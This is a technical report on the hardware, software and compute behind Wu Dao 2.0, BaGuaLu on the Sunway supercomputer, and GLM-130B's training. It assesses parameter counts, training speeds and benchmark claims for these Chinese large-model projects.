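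The team also tested a way to adapt CPM-2 to a task without retraining all 11 billion parameters. They trained only 100 artificial tokens, or 409,600 numbers, to place in the prompt. This method scored within about 2 points of full retraining on seven of eight tasks and about 6 points worse on the eighth, ranking search results. It cut GPU memory use by up to half but took many more training steps.

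The paper reports that each copy of the model was spread over four GPUs during training and that BAAI provided the computing resources, but it doesn't give the total number of GPUs or training tokens. Tsinghua University's article reports that the 198-billion-parameter model needed 320 GPUs "to run", compared with 10,000 for GPT-3. This must refer to training, because Zhang and colleagues wrote software that runs the finished model on a single GPU. The software keeps the experts in the server's ordinary memory and orders them so that one expert's parameters load while the GPU is processing another.

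The comparison with GPT-3 is unreliable. The figure of 10,000 is probably the size of Microsoft's whole cluster, not the part OpenAI used, and GPT-3 did at least sixteen times as much arithmetic per token.

### CogView

CogView (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) generates pictures from Chinese captions by predicting picture tokens the way a language model predicts text. An encoder divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and replaces each square with one of 8,192 codes. The resulting 1,024 tokens follow the caption's tokens in a single sequence, which a GPT-style model with 4 billion parameters learns to predict. To generate a picture, the model takes a caption and predicts the 1,024 picture tokens, which a decoder converts into pixels.

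The main difficulty was arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 65,504. Values in the network's deep layers grew to between 10,000 and 100,000, and an ordinary model of this size broke down within 1,000 training steps. Ding and colleagues rescaled the numbers before the two operations that overflowed, and added a second normalisation to each part of a layer to stop values from building up. The model could then do almost all its arithmetic in 16 bits, while the master weights and optimizer values stayed in 32 bits.

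CogView has the best-documented training run in the programme. The team trained it on 30 million image-text pairs for 144,000 steps of 6.7 million tokens each, using 512 32-GB Nvidia V100s. That makes about 960 billion tokens, but the paper later gives totals of 96 billion for CogView and 56 billion for OpenAI's rival model DALL-E. DALL-E's published settings also imply a total about ten times the paper's figure, so Ding and colleagues probably misplaced a decimal point in both.

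Training CogView on 960 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly half as much as PanGu-α's 200B model, which has fifty times as many parameters. The 512 V100s could have done this in under two weeks at a third of their peak speed.

BAAI announced that CogView had beaten DALL-E. The evidence is a score called FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better. On unblurred pictures CogView scored 27.1 and DALL-E 27.5, practically a tie, and two older and smaller systems did slightly better than either. CogView had a large lead when both the real and the generated pictures were blurred, scoring 13.9 to DALL-E's 45.5 at a medium setting, for example. Because blurring removes fine detail, this suggests that CogView was better at overall composition and colour. Ding and colleagues had to read DALL-E's scores off a graph, because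 OpenAI had not released the model.

They also asked people to choose the best of five pictures. People chose CogView's 37% of the time, and a real photograph that had passed through CogView's encoder and decoder 60% of the time. Three older systems accounted for the remaining 3%, and the test did not include DALL-E.

### How FastMoE moves tokens between GPUs

CPM-2 and CogView could be trained on a few hundred GPUs, but a trillion-parameter MoE model needed software that few people outside Google had in early 2021. Google had trained GShard and Switch Transformer on TPUs, the accelerators it designs for its own data centres, using Mesh TensorFlow, a framework that supported GPUs poorly. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the existing MoE implementations for PyTorch worked on only one GPU, and presents one that spreads the experts over many.

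In FastMoE, each GPU holds a few experts and works on its own share of the tokens. An MoE layer then takes five steps:

1. The gate, which has a copy on every GPU, scores all the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones, two in the team's tests.
2. Each GPU counts how many of its tokens are going to each expert and sends the counts to the other GPUs. Every GPU now knows how many tokens to expect and can reserve memory for them.
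3. Each GPU sorts its tokens by expert and sends each group to the GPU that holds that expert. This is the all-to-all.
4. Each expert processes all the tokens it has received as one batch, and a GPU with several experts runs them at the same time.
5. The results return to the GPUs the tokens came from, which put them back in their original order, multiply each by the gate's score and add up the results for each token.

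The sorting helps because GPUs are fast only when they multiply large matrices. A simple PyTorch version reaches less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed. Training also needs a change to the all-reduce that normally combines gradients. Every GPU has the same gate, so they must combine its gradients, but each expert exists in only one place, so its gradients don't need combining. FastMoE labels every parameter to track which gradients to combine.

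Teams that already used Nvidia's Megatron-LM software could switch to FastMoE with two lines of code. FastMoE was a useful contribution because it let anyone with Nvidia GPUs try a design that had been almost exclusive to Google.

In small speed tests, FastMoE performed 10 trillion operations a second on two V100 GPUs in separate servers and 25 trillion on eight. Speed per GPU therefore fell from 5 trillion to about 3 trillion operations a second, a drop that He and colleagues attributed to communication.

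They also trained a 12-layer GPT model on eight GPUs for 70 hours, once as a dense model and once as an MoE model with 96 experts per layer. Both versions did nearly the same arithmetic per token, but the dense one completed about three times as many steps. The MoE model still ended with lower prediction error, so the extra parameters more than made up for the lost speed.

Synced and Tsinghua University repeat a claim that FastMoE is 47 times faster than a plain PyTorch version. The text of the FastMoE paper does not include that number. If it comes from a test on one GPU, it leaves out communication between GPUs, which is the hard part of training a very large MoE model.

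The March version also could not balance the load between experts. According to SegmentFault, the version behind Wu Dao 2.0 added the balancing methods of GShard and Switch Transformer. In January 2022, Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* noted that there were still no results for large-scale, end-to-end training with FastMoE.

### The 1.75-trillion-parameter model

BAAI gave few details about its largest model when it announced it. It said the model had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, which was more than the 1.6 trillion in Google's Switch Transformer. It also credited FastMoE with making the model possible, so the model was almost certainly a mixture-of-experts model. BAAI also listed benchmarks on which Wu Dao beat American systems.

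Some press reports went further. Feng, in the *South China Morning Post*, called Wu Dao 2.0 the world's most sophisticated language model, ahead of Google's and OpenAI's. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* said it could do everything GPT-3 could do and more. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion*, more carefully attributed the benchmark wins to Wu Dao's "sub-models". For instance, the model that beat DALL-E was CogView, which has 4 billion parameters.

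The table compares what is public about the 1.75-trillion-parameter model with what is public about the others.

| | CPM-2 | CPM-2, MoE version | CogView | The 1.75-trillion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 billion | 198 billion | 4 billion | 1.75 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | up to 11 billion | up to 11 billion | 4 billion | unknown |
| Training tokens | unknown | unknown | about 960 billion | unknown |
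| Hardware | GPUs, number unknown | 320 GPUs | 512 V100s | unknown |
| Task scores | eight tasks | none | image quality and human ratings | none |

Nobody can calculate the training compute without the number of tokens and the number of parameters used for each token. The run may have been long and thorough, or only long enough to show that the system worked. A complete run would normally produce some scores worth publishing, so the absence of published scores suggests a short run, though BAAI may have had other reasons to keep them private.

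The comparison with GPT-3 was misleading even if the parameter count was right, because GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Wu Dao 2.0 would have had to activate a tenth of its parameters to do as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3. The MoE version of CPM-2, from the same programme and the same season, activates about an eighteenth of its parameters. A design with more experts, the usual way to reach a trillion parameters, would activate an even smaller share.

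Switch Transformer is a fairer comparison because it is also an MoE model. Wu Dao 2.0 had 9% more parameters, but Fedus and colleagues had published Switch Transformer's architecture, training data and test results.

### Did a Sunway machine train it?

The Sunway claim starts from reports of the launch. Du wrote that the researchers moved quickly partly because they could use China's supercomputing clusters, with help from members who had worked on the national supercomputer projects. Du added that FastMoE let them train Wu Dao on both supercomputers and ordinary GPUs. Engadget's version is so similar that it is probably not independent evidence. Neither report named a machine, nor did SegmentFault's account of the announcement.

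The memory required gives some support to the idea that the model was trained on a supercomputer. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 1.75 trillion parameters takes 28 TB of memory, which would fill 875 of the larger 32 GB V100s before counting any intermediate results. CogView's 512 GPUs had about 16 TB in total. The team could have found more GPUs or moved part of the data to the servers' ordinary memory, but a large supercomputer would have had more than enough memory.

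The staffing is also consistent with this, since most of the people who wrote FastMoE also worked on BaGuaLu, the software for training MoE models on a new Sunway supercomputer. Slides from Tang's group (Tsinghua KEG, 2023) listed Sunway among four kinds of processor that could run the group's later model GLM-130B.

The published version of FastMoE could not have run on a Sunway machine because it relies on code written for Nvidia GPUs and on Nvidia's communication library. A Sunway version would have needed new code for both. The team may well have had such a version by June 2021. Alternatively, reporters may have heard that FastMoE *could* work on supercomputers and written that Wu Dao had trained on one.

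It seems more likely than not that a Sunway machine did at least some of the training for the largest model. The evidence is circumstantial and does not cover CogView, which ran on V100s, or CPM-2, whose paper describes only GPUs.

### What became of the programme

Wu Dao's researchers had more lasting influence than its largest model. Several of them worked with Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of Tang's Tsinghua laboratory in 2019 and was discussing applications of Wu Dao with BAAI in March 2021. Tsinghua and Zhipu developed the GLM line together. In his 2024 slides, *GLM*, Tang traces the line from the 10-billion-parameter model of 2021 through GLM-130B in 2022 and the chatbot ChatGLM in 2023 to GLM-4 in January 2024. The group openly released GLM-130B, a dense model with less than a tenth of Wu Dao 2.0's parameters.

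Other authors went on to lead rival projects. Zhilin Yang, who worked on FastMoE, founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, in 2023. Junyang Lin, a CogView author at Alibaba, became technical lead of the company's Qwen models. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reported on a January 2026 panel of leading Chinese developers, which featured Alibaba, Tencent, Kimi and Knowledge Atlas (Zhipu's English name). Of these four companies, Alibaba, Kimi and Zhipu had links to Wu Dao.

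BAAI moved away from record parameter counts. Its Wu Dao 3.0 of June 2023 was a collection of smaller open models, including the Aquila language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. Later that year it released BGE, a family of open models that convert text into vectors for search. By June 2026, its annual conference featured AI agents, according to *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026). One agent, developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, reads heart scans. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, said it was as accurate as the hospital's best cardiologists.

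## What did BaGuaLu achieve on the Sunway supercomputer?

BaGuaLu is software for training very large mixture-of-experts (MoE) models on the new-generation Sunway supercomputer. The machine uses Chinese processors and may also have trained part of Wu Dao 2.0. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and BAAI presented BaGuaLu at a parallel-programming conference in April 2022. They ran a 14.5-trillion-parameter model at slightly over one exaFLOPS, or 10^18 operations a second, and reported that the machine could train a model with 174 trillion parameters. The 174 trillion figure mainly reflects how much memory the machine has. No account of the work describes a model trained for long enough to be useful.

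### The SW26010-Pro

Sunway TaihuLight, the older machine in Wuxi, has no 16-bit arithmetic. Its designers planned to add it in the successor. Tom's Hardware's *Architecture of Chinese Exascale Supercomputer Proposed* describes their target as about one exaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, for simulations, and four in 16-bit.

Each node of the new machine has one SW26010-Pro processor and 96 GB of memory. The processor has six core groups joined by a ring. Each core group has one management core and 64 compute cores in an 8-by-8 grid, according to *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (2021), so each node has 390 cores.

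A compute core works on 512 bits at a time, enough for eight 64-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit ones. If it does a multiplication and an addition on all thirty-two in one clock cycle, it performs 64 operations. At 2.25 billion cycles a second, the 384 compute cores reach 55.3 teraFLOPS, which is the processor's official 16-bit peak. A core of Huawei's Ascend 910 performs 8,192 operations per cycle because it has a unit dedicated to multiplying small matrices.

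The table compares the two processors, with Sunway figures from *New Sunway*, an online compilation of the machine's specifications.

| | SW26010-Pro | Ascend 910 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 55 teraFLOPS | 256 teraFLOPS |
| Memory | 96 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 307 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy | about 180 | about 210 |
| Memory per teraFLOPS | 1.7 GB | 0.125 GB |

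The Sunway chip is slow for training, with about a fifth of the Ascend's speed and a quarter of its bandwidth. It uses DDR4, the memory found in ordinary servers, while AI accelerators use much faster stacked memory. But relative to its speed, it has fourteen times as much memory as the Ascend, so it suits an MoE model much better than a dense model like GPT-3.

The chip's arithmetic speed has also grown more than its memory bandwidth. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer*, compared it with TaihuLight's processor. Peak 64-bit speed rose by a factor of 4.5 and memory bandwidth by only 2.25, so to reach peak speed a program has to do twice as much work with each byte it fetches. To help, the designers gave each compute core 256 KB of fast local memory, up from 64 KB. Programs have to move data in and out of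 this memory themselves, although they can set part of it aside as an automatic cache.

Because the chips are slow, a large run also needs many of them, which makes the network more important. Nodes are grouped into supernodes of 256, within which they can communicate at full speed. The links out of a supernode have three-sixteenths of the capacity of those inside it, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). This is acceptable for many simulations, because each processor handles one region of, say, the atmosphere and mostly exchanges data with its neighbours. But an MoE model sends tokens to experts anywhere in the machine, including those in other supernodes.

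BaGuaLu ran on 96,000 nodes, or 37.44 million cores. The machine's exact size is unclear. The flame-simulation paper gives 102,400 nodes, and Zhu and colleagues give 108,960. The figure of 107,520 is more common, and it matches the 41,932,800 cores that physicists used in *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021).

### How the machine became known

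China used to submit its fastest machines to the TOP500, but it never submitted this Sunway machine. The TOP500 is a twice-yearly ranking based on LINPACK, a test that solves a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In late October 2021, The Next Platform, a supercomputing news site, cited an unnamed source who said two Chinese machines had passed one exaFLOPS on LINPACK that March.

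A month later David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave more details at SC21, the main American supercomputing conference. He called the Sunway machine OceanLight and put its LINPACK speed at 1.05 exaFLOPS out of a peak of 1.3, according to FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*. Japan's Fugaku, the official number one, has a peak of about half that. A system of 96,000 nodes would have a peak of 1.3 exaFLOPS, so the LINPACK run may have used the same part of the machine as BaGuaLu.

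These reports were second-hand, but Chinese scientists were openly publishing work done on the machine. Inside Quantum Technology's *2021 Gordon Bell Prize goes to Chinese researchers’ exascale-powered quantum supremacy challenge* reports that a quantum circuit simulation run on the new Sunway won the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's main award, at SC21. It also reports that three of the six nominations used the machine. The BaGuaLu paper then revealed more about the architecture. Slashdot's *How China Built an Exascale Supercomputer Out of Old 14nm Tech* quotes an article that drew on the paper and placed the machine in Wuxi, but *New Sunway* gives its location as "maybe" Qingdao.

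Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, confirmed to the South China Morning Post (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*) that nobody had submitted benchmark results from OceanLight. The most likely reason is political. The US put Sunway-related bodies on its Entity List in April 2021, a month after the LINPACK run, The Next Platform reported. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not permitted to submit results and that the aim was to avoid American attention. The Next Platform also suggested that China might not have wanted to publish a result that an American machine would soon beat.

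In June 2026 a different Chinese machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaFLOPS. Fortune (2026) counted five publicly verified exascale computers, and OceanLight was still not among them.

### Splitting the model

Several of the researchers later described their main problems in *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues). They had to decide how to split the work, store the data and keep the load even, and what precision to use.

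The team's method, MoDa, combined data parallelism with expert parallelism, which places different experts on different nodes. As in FastMoE, each node processes its own share of the text and holds some of the experts, along with a copy of the layers that all tokens pass through, such as attention.

Unlike tensor parallelism, MoDa does not split individual matrices between nodes, and it avoids the idle time of pipeline parallelism. PanGu-α needed both techniques because a dense model of its size does not fit on one processor. In an MoE model, most of the parameters belong to the experts, so the shared layers can be small enough to copy everywhere.

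The memory available for shared parameters depends on how a program uses the chip. *SwFormer* (Wu, Zhu and Chen, 2025), a later paper on the same machine, describes two modes. A program can treat the six core groups as separate processors with 16 GB each, or let all six share the node's 96 GB. In the first mode, a billion shared parameters at 16 bytes each would fill a core group's memory. In the second, the node needs only one copy of them, which leaves 80 GB for experts and intermediate results.

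### Matrix multiplication and 16-bit numbers

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which is hard to do efficiently with small local memories. A core usually computes one square block of the result at a time, keeping the block's running totals in local memory while it reads the matching rows and columns of the two inputs. The larger the block, the more operations the core performs per byte read.

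A core working alone on a 256-by-256 block would fill all 256 KB of its memory with the 32-bit totals, leaving no room for the inputs. At each step it would read 512 16-bit numbers, or 1,024 bytes, and perform about 131,000 operations. That is 128 operations per byte, fewer than the 180 it needs to stay busy.

The 64 cores of a group can solve this by sharing the work. Together they have 16 MB of local memory, and each core can read the others' local memory without going through main memory. A block of 1,024 by 1,024 then takes 4 MB and allows 512 operations per byte. But the program has to coordinate all 64 cores so that each has the right data at the right moment. On Nvidia chips, the company's own libraries handle this coordination.

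BaGuaLu used mixed precision because the chip is four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. Small gradients can vanish, however, because the usual 16-bit format cannot represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10^-8. The standard remedy is loss scaling, in which the program multiplies the model's error by a large factor, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. This makes every gradient 1,024 times as large, so a gradient of 10^-8, which would have become zero, is now about 10^-5, which the format can represent. The program divides the gradients by the same factor before it updates the 32-bit weights. If the factor is so large that some gradients overflow, the program skips that update and reduces the factor.

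### Moving tokens between 96,000 nodes

In a plain all-to-all over the whole machine, each node would send 95,999 separate messages at every MoE layer. A node working on a few thousand tokens would have nothing to send to most of the others and only one token for many of the rest. Every message has a fixed overhead regardless of size, so the machine would spend most of its time on that overhead.

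BaGuaLu therefore made the exchange hierarchical, following the layout of the network. The 96,000 nodes form 375 supernodes, and each node can be given a position from 1 to 256 within its own. The exchange then takes two steps:

1. Inside each supernode, the nodes sort tokens by the position of their destination. Node 7 collects every token bound for a node 7 anywhere in the machine.
2. Node 7 sends one bundle to the node 7 of each other supernode.

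A node now sends 255 messages in the first step and 374 in the second, for a total of 629. The same number of bytes crosses the slow links between supernodes, but in far fewer and larger messages.

Uneven routing causes another delay. All nodes have to finish an MoE layer before the next one can start, so if one expert gets three times its share of tokens, the other nodes wait for it. Google's Switch Transformer limited the tokens per expert and let the excess skip the layer. BaGuaLu's method, SWIPE, also sets a limit but moves the excess tokens to experts that still have room. This balances the work and processes every token, though some go to an expert that the gate did not pick. That seems a sensible trade for speed on a machine this large, but only a long training run could show whether it harms what the model learns.

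The last part, a partitioned optimizer, splits the 32-bit weights and Adam averages of the shared layers among the nodes, as ZeRO does. For a billion shared parameters, this cuts each node's storage for these values from 12 GB to 125 KB. It also saves time, because updating weights takes very little arithmetic per byte, so the chip's slow memory limits the speed of the update.

### One exaFLOPS

The 96,000 nodes have a combined 16-bit peak of 5.3 exaFLOPS, or 55.3 teraFLOPS each. Training the 14.5-trillion-parameter model ran at just over one exaFLOPS, about 19% of that peak, which averages 10.4 teraFLOPS per node. Narayanan and colleagues measured 140 teraFLOPS per A100, so about 7,100 A100s running at that rate would have matched BaGuaLu's total throughput. The comparison somewhat favours the A100s, because Narayanan and colleagues trained dense models, which need no all-to-all communication,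 and counted recomputed operations.

Results from other programs indicate what the Sunway machine can do. The HPL-MxP figure in the table comes from a 2023 conference paper listed in *Sunway 处理器架构分析* (2021), an online analysis of Sunway processors. The right-hand column uses the peak performance for each program's precision and core count.

| Program | Speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP (linear equations, mostly 16-bit) | 5 exaFLOPS | about 88% |
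| LINPACK (linear equations, 64-bit) | 1.05 exaFLOPS | about 81% |
| BaGuaLu, 14.5 trillion parameters | just over 1 exaFLOPS | about 19% |
| HPCG (equations with few non-zero terms, 64-bit) | 0.006 exaFLOPS | about 0.4% |

The programs rank by how much arithmetic they do per byte of data. HPL-MxP and LINPACK multiply enormous matrices, so they can reuse data many times. HPCG, which resembles many real simulations, does less than one operation for each byte it reads. Zhu and colleagues rewrote HPCG to avoid storing the matrix, and its speed rose from 5.9 to 27.6 petaFLOPS. Language-model training lies in between because it alternates large multiplications with steps that mostly move data.

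19% is low, but respectable for an MoE model on a chip with no matrix units, using software written largely from scratch. The absolute speed was also very high for 2022, enough to complete GPT-3's training compute in under four days if a dense model could run as fast.

### The 174-trillion-parameter model

The larger model, with 174 trillion parameters, tested the machine's memory capacity. The 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes of memory in total, or 53 bytes per parameter. Training with Adam in mixed precision takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the model would fill about 30% of the memory and leave the rest for intermediate results, communication buffers and the operating system.

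| | 14.5 trillion parameters | 174 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per node, if spread evenly | 150 million | 1.8 billion |
| Memory available per parameter | 636 bytes | 53 bytes |
| Memory needed at 16 bytes per parameter | 0.23 petabytes | 2.8 petabytes |
| Share of the machine's memory | 2.5% | 30% |

The claim is easy to believe because the machine has 9.2 petabytes of memory and the model needs 2.8. The smaller model would fit about forty times over, so memory cannot be why the team chose it for the speed result. The headline comparison of 174 trillion parameters to the approximate number of synapses in a human brain is also only about size.

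Accounts differ on whether anyone trained the larger model. In the conference paper's abstract, the team wrote that BaGuaLu "has the capability to train" models of that size. In the Chinese abstract of a later article, however, Ma and colleagues wrote that they had trained a 174-trillion-parameter model. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reported it as a trained model with uses from self-driving cars to scientific research. The Next Platform's coverage treated BaGuaLu itself as a model, but it is software for training models.

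Both versions can be true if "trained" means that the program completed some training steps. A few steps are enough to measure speed or to show that a model fits in memory. Neither model has a known run length or benchmark score, and no weights have been released. If the team had trained a model with more than eighty times GPT-3's parameters well, it would have had strong reason to publish the scores.

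Speed was probably not the obstacle to a full training run. If the 14.5-trillion-parameter model used 10 billion parameters for each token (a guess for illustration), training it on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 had, would take 1.8 × 10^22 operations. At one exaFLOPS, that is five hours.

The model might not learn much in those five hours. Even if each node processes only one sequence of 1,024 tokens per step, the whole machine uses 98 million tokens per step, about fifteen times as many as CogView's run did. It would go through the 300 billion tokens in roughly 3,000 steps, while PanGu-α's largest model took 260,000. Larger steps can make up for fewer updates only to a point, and 3,000 updates are very few for a model trained from scratch.

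Each expert would also be trained on little text. In the same example, each token passes through one part in 1,450 of the model, so an average parameter would be trained on about 200 million of the 300 billion tokens. With 174 trillion parameters, that would fall to 17 million tokens, about the length of a hundred-odd novels. PanGu-α's team had collected around 260 billion tokens of Chinese text. A model this large needed much more text than anyone in China is known to have had ready in 2021, and a smaller model would have made better use of the text available.

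Saving the 174-trillion-parameter model during training would also have been slow. Long runs need regular checkpoints because some of the 96,000 nodes will fail. The model's 32-bit weights and Adam averages come to about 2.1 petabytes, so each save would take 35 minutes even at a terabyte per second.

### Neural networks for science

Most later AI work on the machine has been scientific and has usually used small networks. An early application to quantum physics used a network with about 50,000 parameters, roughly three million times fewer than GPT-3, according to *NNQS-Transformer* (2023). In 2022, another group ran a framework combining neural networks with conventional simulation to study systems of many interacting quantum particles, according to The Next Platform's *China Stretches Another AI Framework To Exascale*.

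In these projects, the network describes the quantum state of a system. The program draws samples from the network, calculates the energy of each one and adjusts the network to lower the average. This is real training, but it needs no text data, and the samples can be spread over a huge number of processors that rarely need to communicate, so it suits the Sunway machine very well. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Chinese Researchers Achieve 98% Scalability in neural-network Quantum Chemistry on Sunway Supercomputer* describes a later project that modelled molecules on 37 million cores. Its weak-scaling efficiency was 98%, meaning that each core lost only about 2% of its speed when the problem grew along with the machine.

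Other groups have put neural networks inside conventional simulations. *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* used them for some of the physics in a model of the whole atmosphere that ran on 34 million cores, and reproduced the extreme rain that hit northern China in July 2023. The machine was built for this kind of work and is good at it, but that has little bearing on whether it could produce a competitive language model.

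### Language models on Sunway hardware after 2022

Researchers have also kept improving the software for language models. Wu and colleagues' SwFormer, from November 2025, splits each operation into small pieces, measures in advance which way of splitting is fastest, and reorders the pieces to keep all six core groups busy. The splitting made training of GPT-3-style models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times as fast as with the existing Sunway libraries. The reordering gave a further speedup of up to 1.32 times on GPT-style models. So more than three years after BaGuaLu, there was still considerable speed to gain on models less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. The abstract reports speeds and does not mention a finished model.

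Sunway's developers have also built a separate accelerator for AI. *SW-IntraCC*, by Zhao, Gu and colleagues, described training runs of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 128 of these cards in June 2025. Each card has about 60 GB of fast stacked memory, which the SW26010-Pro lacks, and hardware designed for matrix multiplication. The compute cores are still arranged in core groups, with four groups per card and 32 cores in each.

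The team split each copy of the model into 16 pipeline stages, one per card, and ran eight copies. A stage has about 4.4 billion parameters, which would take 70 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, more than the card holds. A core group could also normally use only its own 15 GB, so the program had to keep fetching data from the server. Communication took over 20% of the training time. Because the same hardware moved data for calculations and between core groups, the two kinds of transfer could not overlap, and the arithmetic units were idle at least half the time.

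Zhao and colleagues set aside part of the memory for all four core groups to share. Each group writes its results there once and the others read them, whereas previously the groups passed data around a ring in three rounds. In tests on a single card, the new method was 2.15 times as fast for 4 MB transfers, but the advantage mostly disappeared for large ones. The fix is useful, and it suggests that Sunway's AI hardware was still at an early stage in 2025.

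### BaGuaLu-2

Jidong Zhai, one of BaGuaLu's developers, later worked on a successor that does not use Sunway processors. In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained MoE models on up to 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor, each with a 16-bit peak of 480 teraFLOPS and 64 GB of memory.

| | BaGuaLu (2022) | BaGuaLu-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 96,000 SW26010-Pro | 12,288 GPUs |
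| Combined 16-bit peak | 5.3 exaFLOPS | 5.9 exaFLOPS |
| Speed in training | just over 1 exaFLOPS | 2.0 exaFLOPS |
| Utilisation | about 19% | 35% |
| Parameters in the model | 14.5 trillion | 1.04 trillion |

The two machines have almost the same peak performance, but the GPUs trained about twice as fast with an eighth as many processors. Some of the speedup comes from four more years of work on MoE software rather than from the chips. The models also differ. The newer one has a fourteenth as many parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token, a design similar to the MoE models that Chinese companies were releasing by then.

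Uneven routing was still a problem in 2026, though a milder one. In a test on 512 GPUs, the load was fairly even in 97% of steps, but in the rest the imbalance reached 2.6 times. An overloaded GPU could run out of memory and crash the whole job, and a restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. BaGuaLu-2 monitors the load and, for each small batch, recomputes intermediate results, moves them to the server's ordinary memory or stores them in fewer bits. Across all sizes, it was 13 to 14% faster on average than the two systems Zhai and colleagues compared it with. Like the first BaGuaLu, it was a test of training speed, and the team reported no scores for what the models had learned.

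## Why did most Chinese teams train on Nvidia GPUs?

In early 2022, a Chinese team training a large language model could consider four kinds of hardware: Nvidia GPUs, Huawei's Ascend processors, the new Sunway supercomputer and accelerators from Hygon, a Chinese chip company. Most teams used Nvidia. The best-documented case is GLM-130B, a dense model with 130 billion parameters from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. Its developers got their training code to run on all four that spring, then trained the model on 768 Nvidia A100s, largely because Zhipu offered them.

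### A project without a computer

Tang Jie's laboratory at Tsinghua, the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), conceived GLM-130B in December 2021. It wanted a model that was good in both Chinese and English and that anyone could download and run on a single server. According to Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* (2022), the group had built its previous model, the 1.75-trillion-parameter Wu Dao, by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. If each token went to one expert per layer, Wu Dao used only about 4.8 billion parameters at a time, so GLM-130B does some 27 times as much arithmetic per token with about a thirteenth of the parameters.

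The team had no machine for this, and at first no organisation would pay for such a large project and let the result be given away for free. In January 2022 a sponsor lent the team a small number of GPUs for tests, and the team found that it had badly underestimated the job. Machines failed at random, so the team started testing them with HPCG, the equation-solving benchmark, before each run. Megatron and DeepSpeed are American software libraries for training on Nvidia GPUs. Their code for combining pipeline parallelism with the other methods had only just come out and needed a lot of debugging. Tsinghua's PACMAN group, which included several of BaGuaLu's developers, helped fix most of the bugs.

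### Trials on Ascend, Hygon and Sunway machines

By March the team was still short of computing power, but several partners let it test the model on their Ascend 910, Hygon, Nvidia and Sunway machines. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the team's problems month by month. It does not identify which machine had which fault, though some of the numbers are clues.

The GLM-130B team first had to adapt its code. Each operator, or step of the computation, needs a version written for the chip it runs on, and these versions differ greatly between the four platforms. In March, training was much slower than the team had expected because the element-wise operators were slow on long vectors. These operators apply the same small calculation to every number in a vector, and a language model uses them constantly between matrix multiplications. GLM-130B represents each token as a vector of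 12,288 numbers, so these operators took up a significant share of the training time.

Another problem was that each processor on one machine had so little memory that the team had to split the model into too many pipeline stages. A longer pipeline needs more text sequences per step to stay busy. With 64 stages, for example, keeping idle time to 4% of useful time takes about 1,600 sequences for each copy of the model, or nearly 13,000 for eight copies. The team's batches reached 12,000 sequences, and the model learned badly. At the final run's sequence length, a batch that size holds about 25 million tokens, nearly three times what the final run used per step.

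The team also couldn't start a job on more than 2,000 nodes until it changed Linux's network settings, which let it use 6,000. The machine was probably the Sunway or a Hygon system, since Peng Cheng Laboratory's Ascend cluster had only 512 servers. The memory problem is also consistent with the Sunway, if the team treated each core group as a separate processor with 16 GB.

Other faults had little to do with the chips. One trial in April failed after a week because the program that loads the text used different random seeds for different pipeline stages, so the last stage checked the model's predictions against the wrong text. The same program had earlier failed to save its seed properly, so training could not resume exactly from a checkpoint.

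The team got its training code running on all four platforms with a lot of help from the machines' owners, and called this "a surprising achievement". But getting code to run is much easier than training at a good speed for two months, and the team gave no speeds for the Chinese machines.

### Two months on 768 A100s

On 26 April Zhipu AI offered 96 servers, each with eight 40 GB A100s, for 60 days. The team tested for another week, began training on 6 May and stopped on 3 July after 400 billion tokens, about half Chinese and half English. In its accounts of the project, the team attributes the move to Zhipu's offer and does not mention that the other machines had proved unable to do the job.

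Zeng and colleagues had also chosen the model's size to suit the A100, so that users could run it without a cluster. At 16 bits each, its 130 billion parameters take up 260 GB, which fits into the 320 GB of memory in a single A100 server. The team later compressed the weights to 4 bits each, with almost no loss in test scores, so that the model could run on four of Nvidia's RTX 3090 gaming cards. The people most likely to download the model already had Nvidia GPUs or could rent them.

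The team split each layer over four GPUs and the 70 layers into eight stages, so one copy of the model took 32 GPUs. The cluster held 24 copies. Each copy processed 176 sequences per step, which kept the pipeline's idle time to about 4%. Splitting each layer over all eight GPUs in a server would have shortened the pipeline further, but using four per layer worked better in tests.

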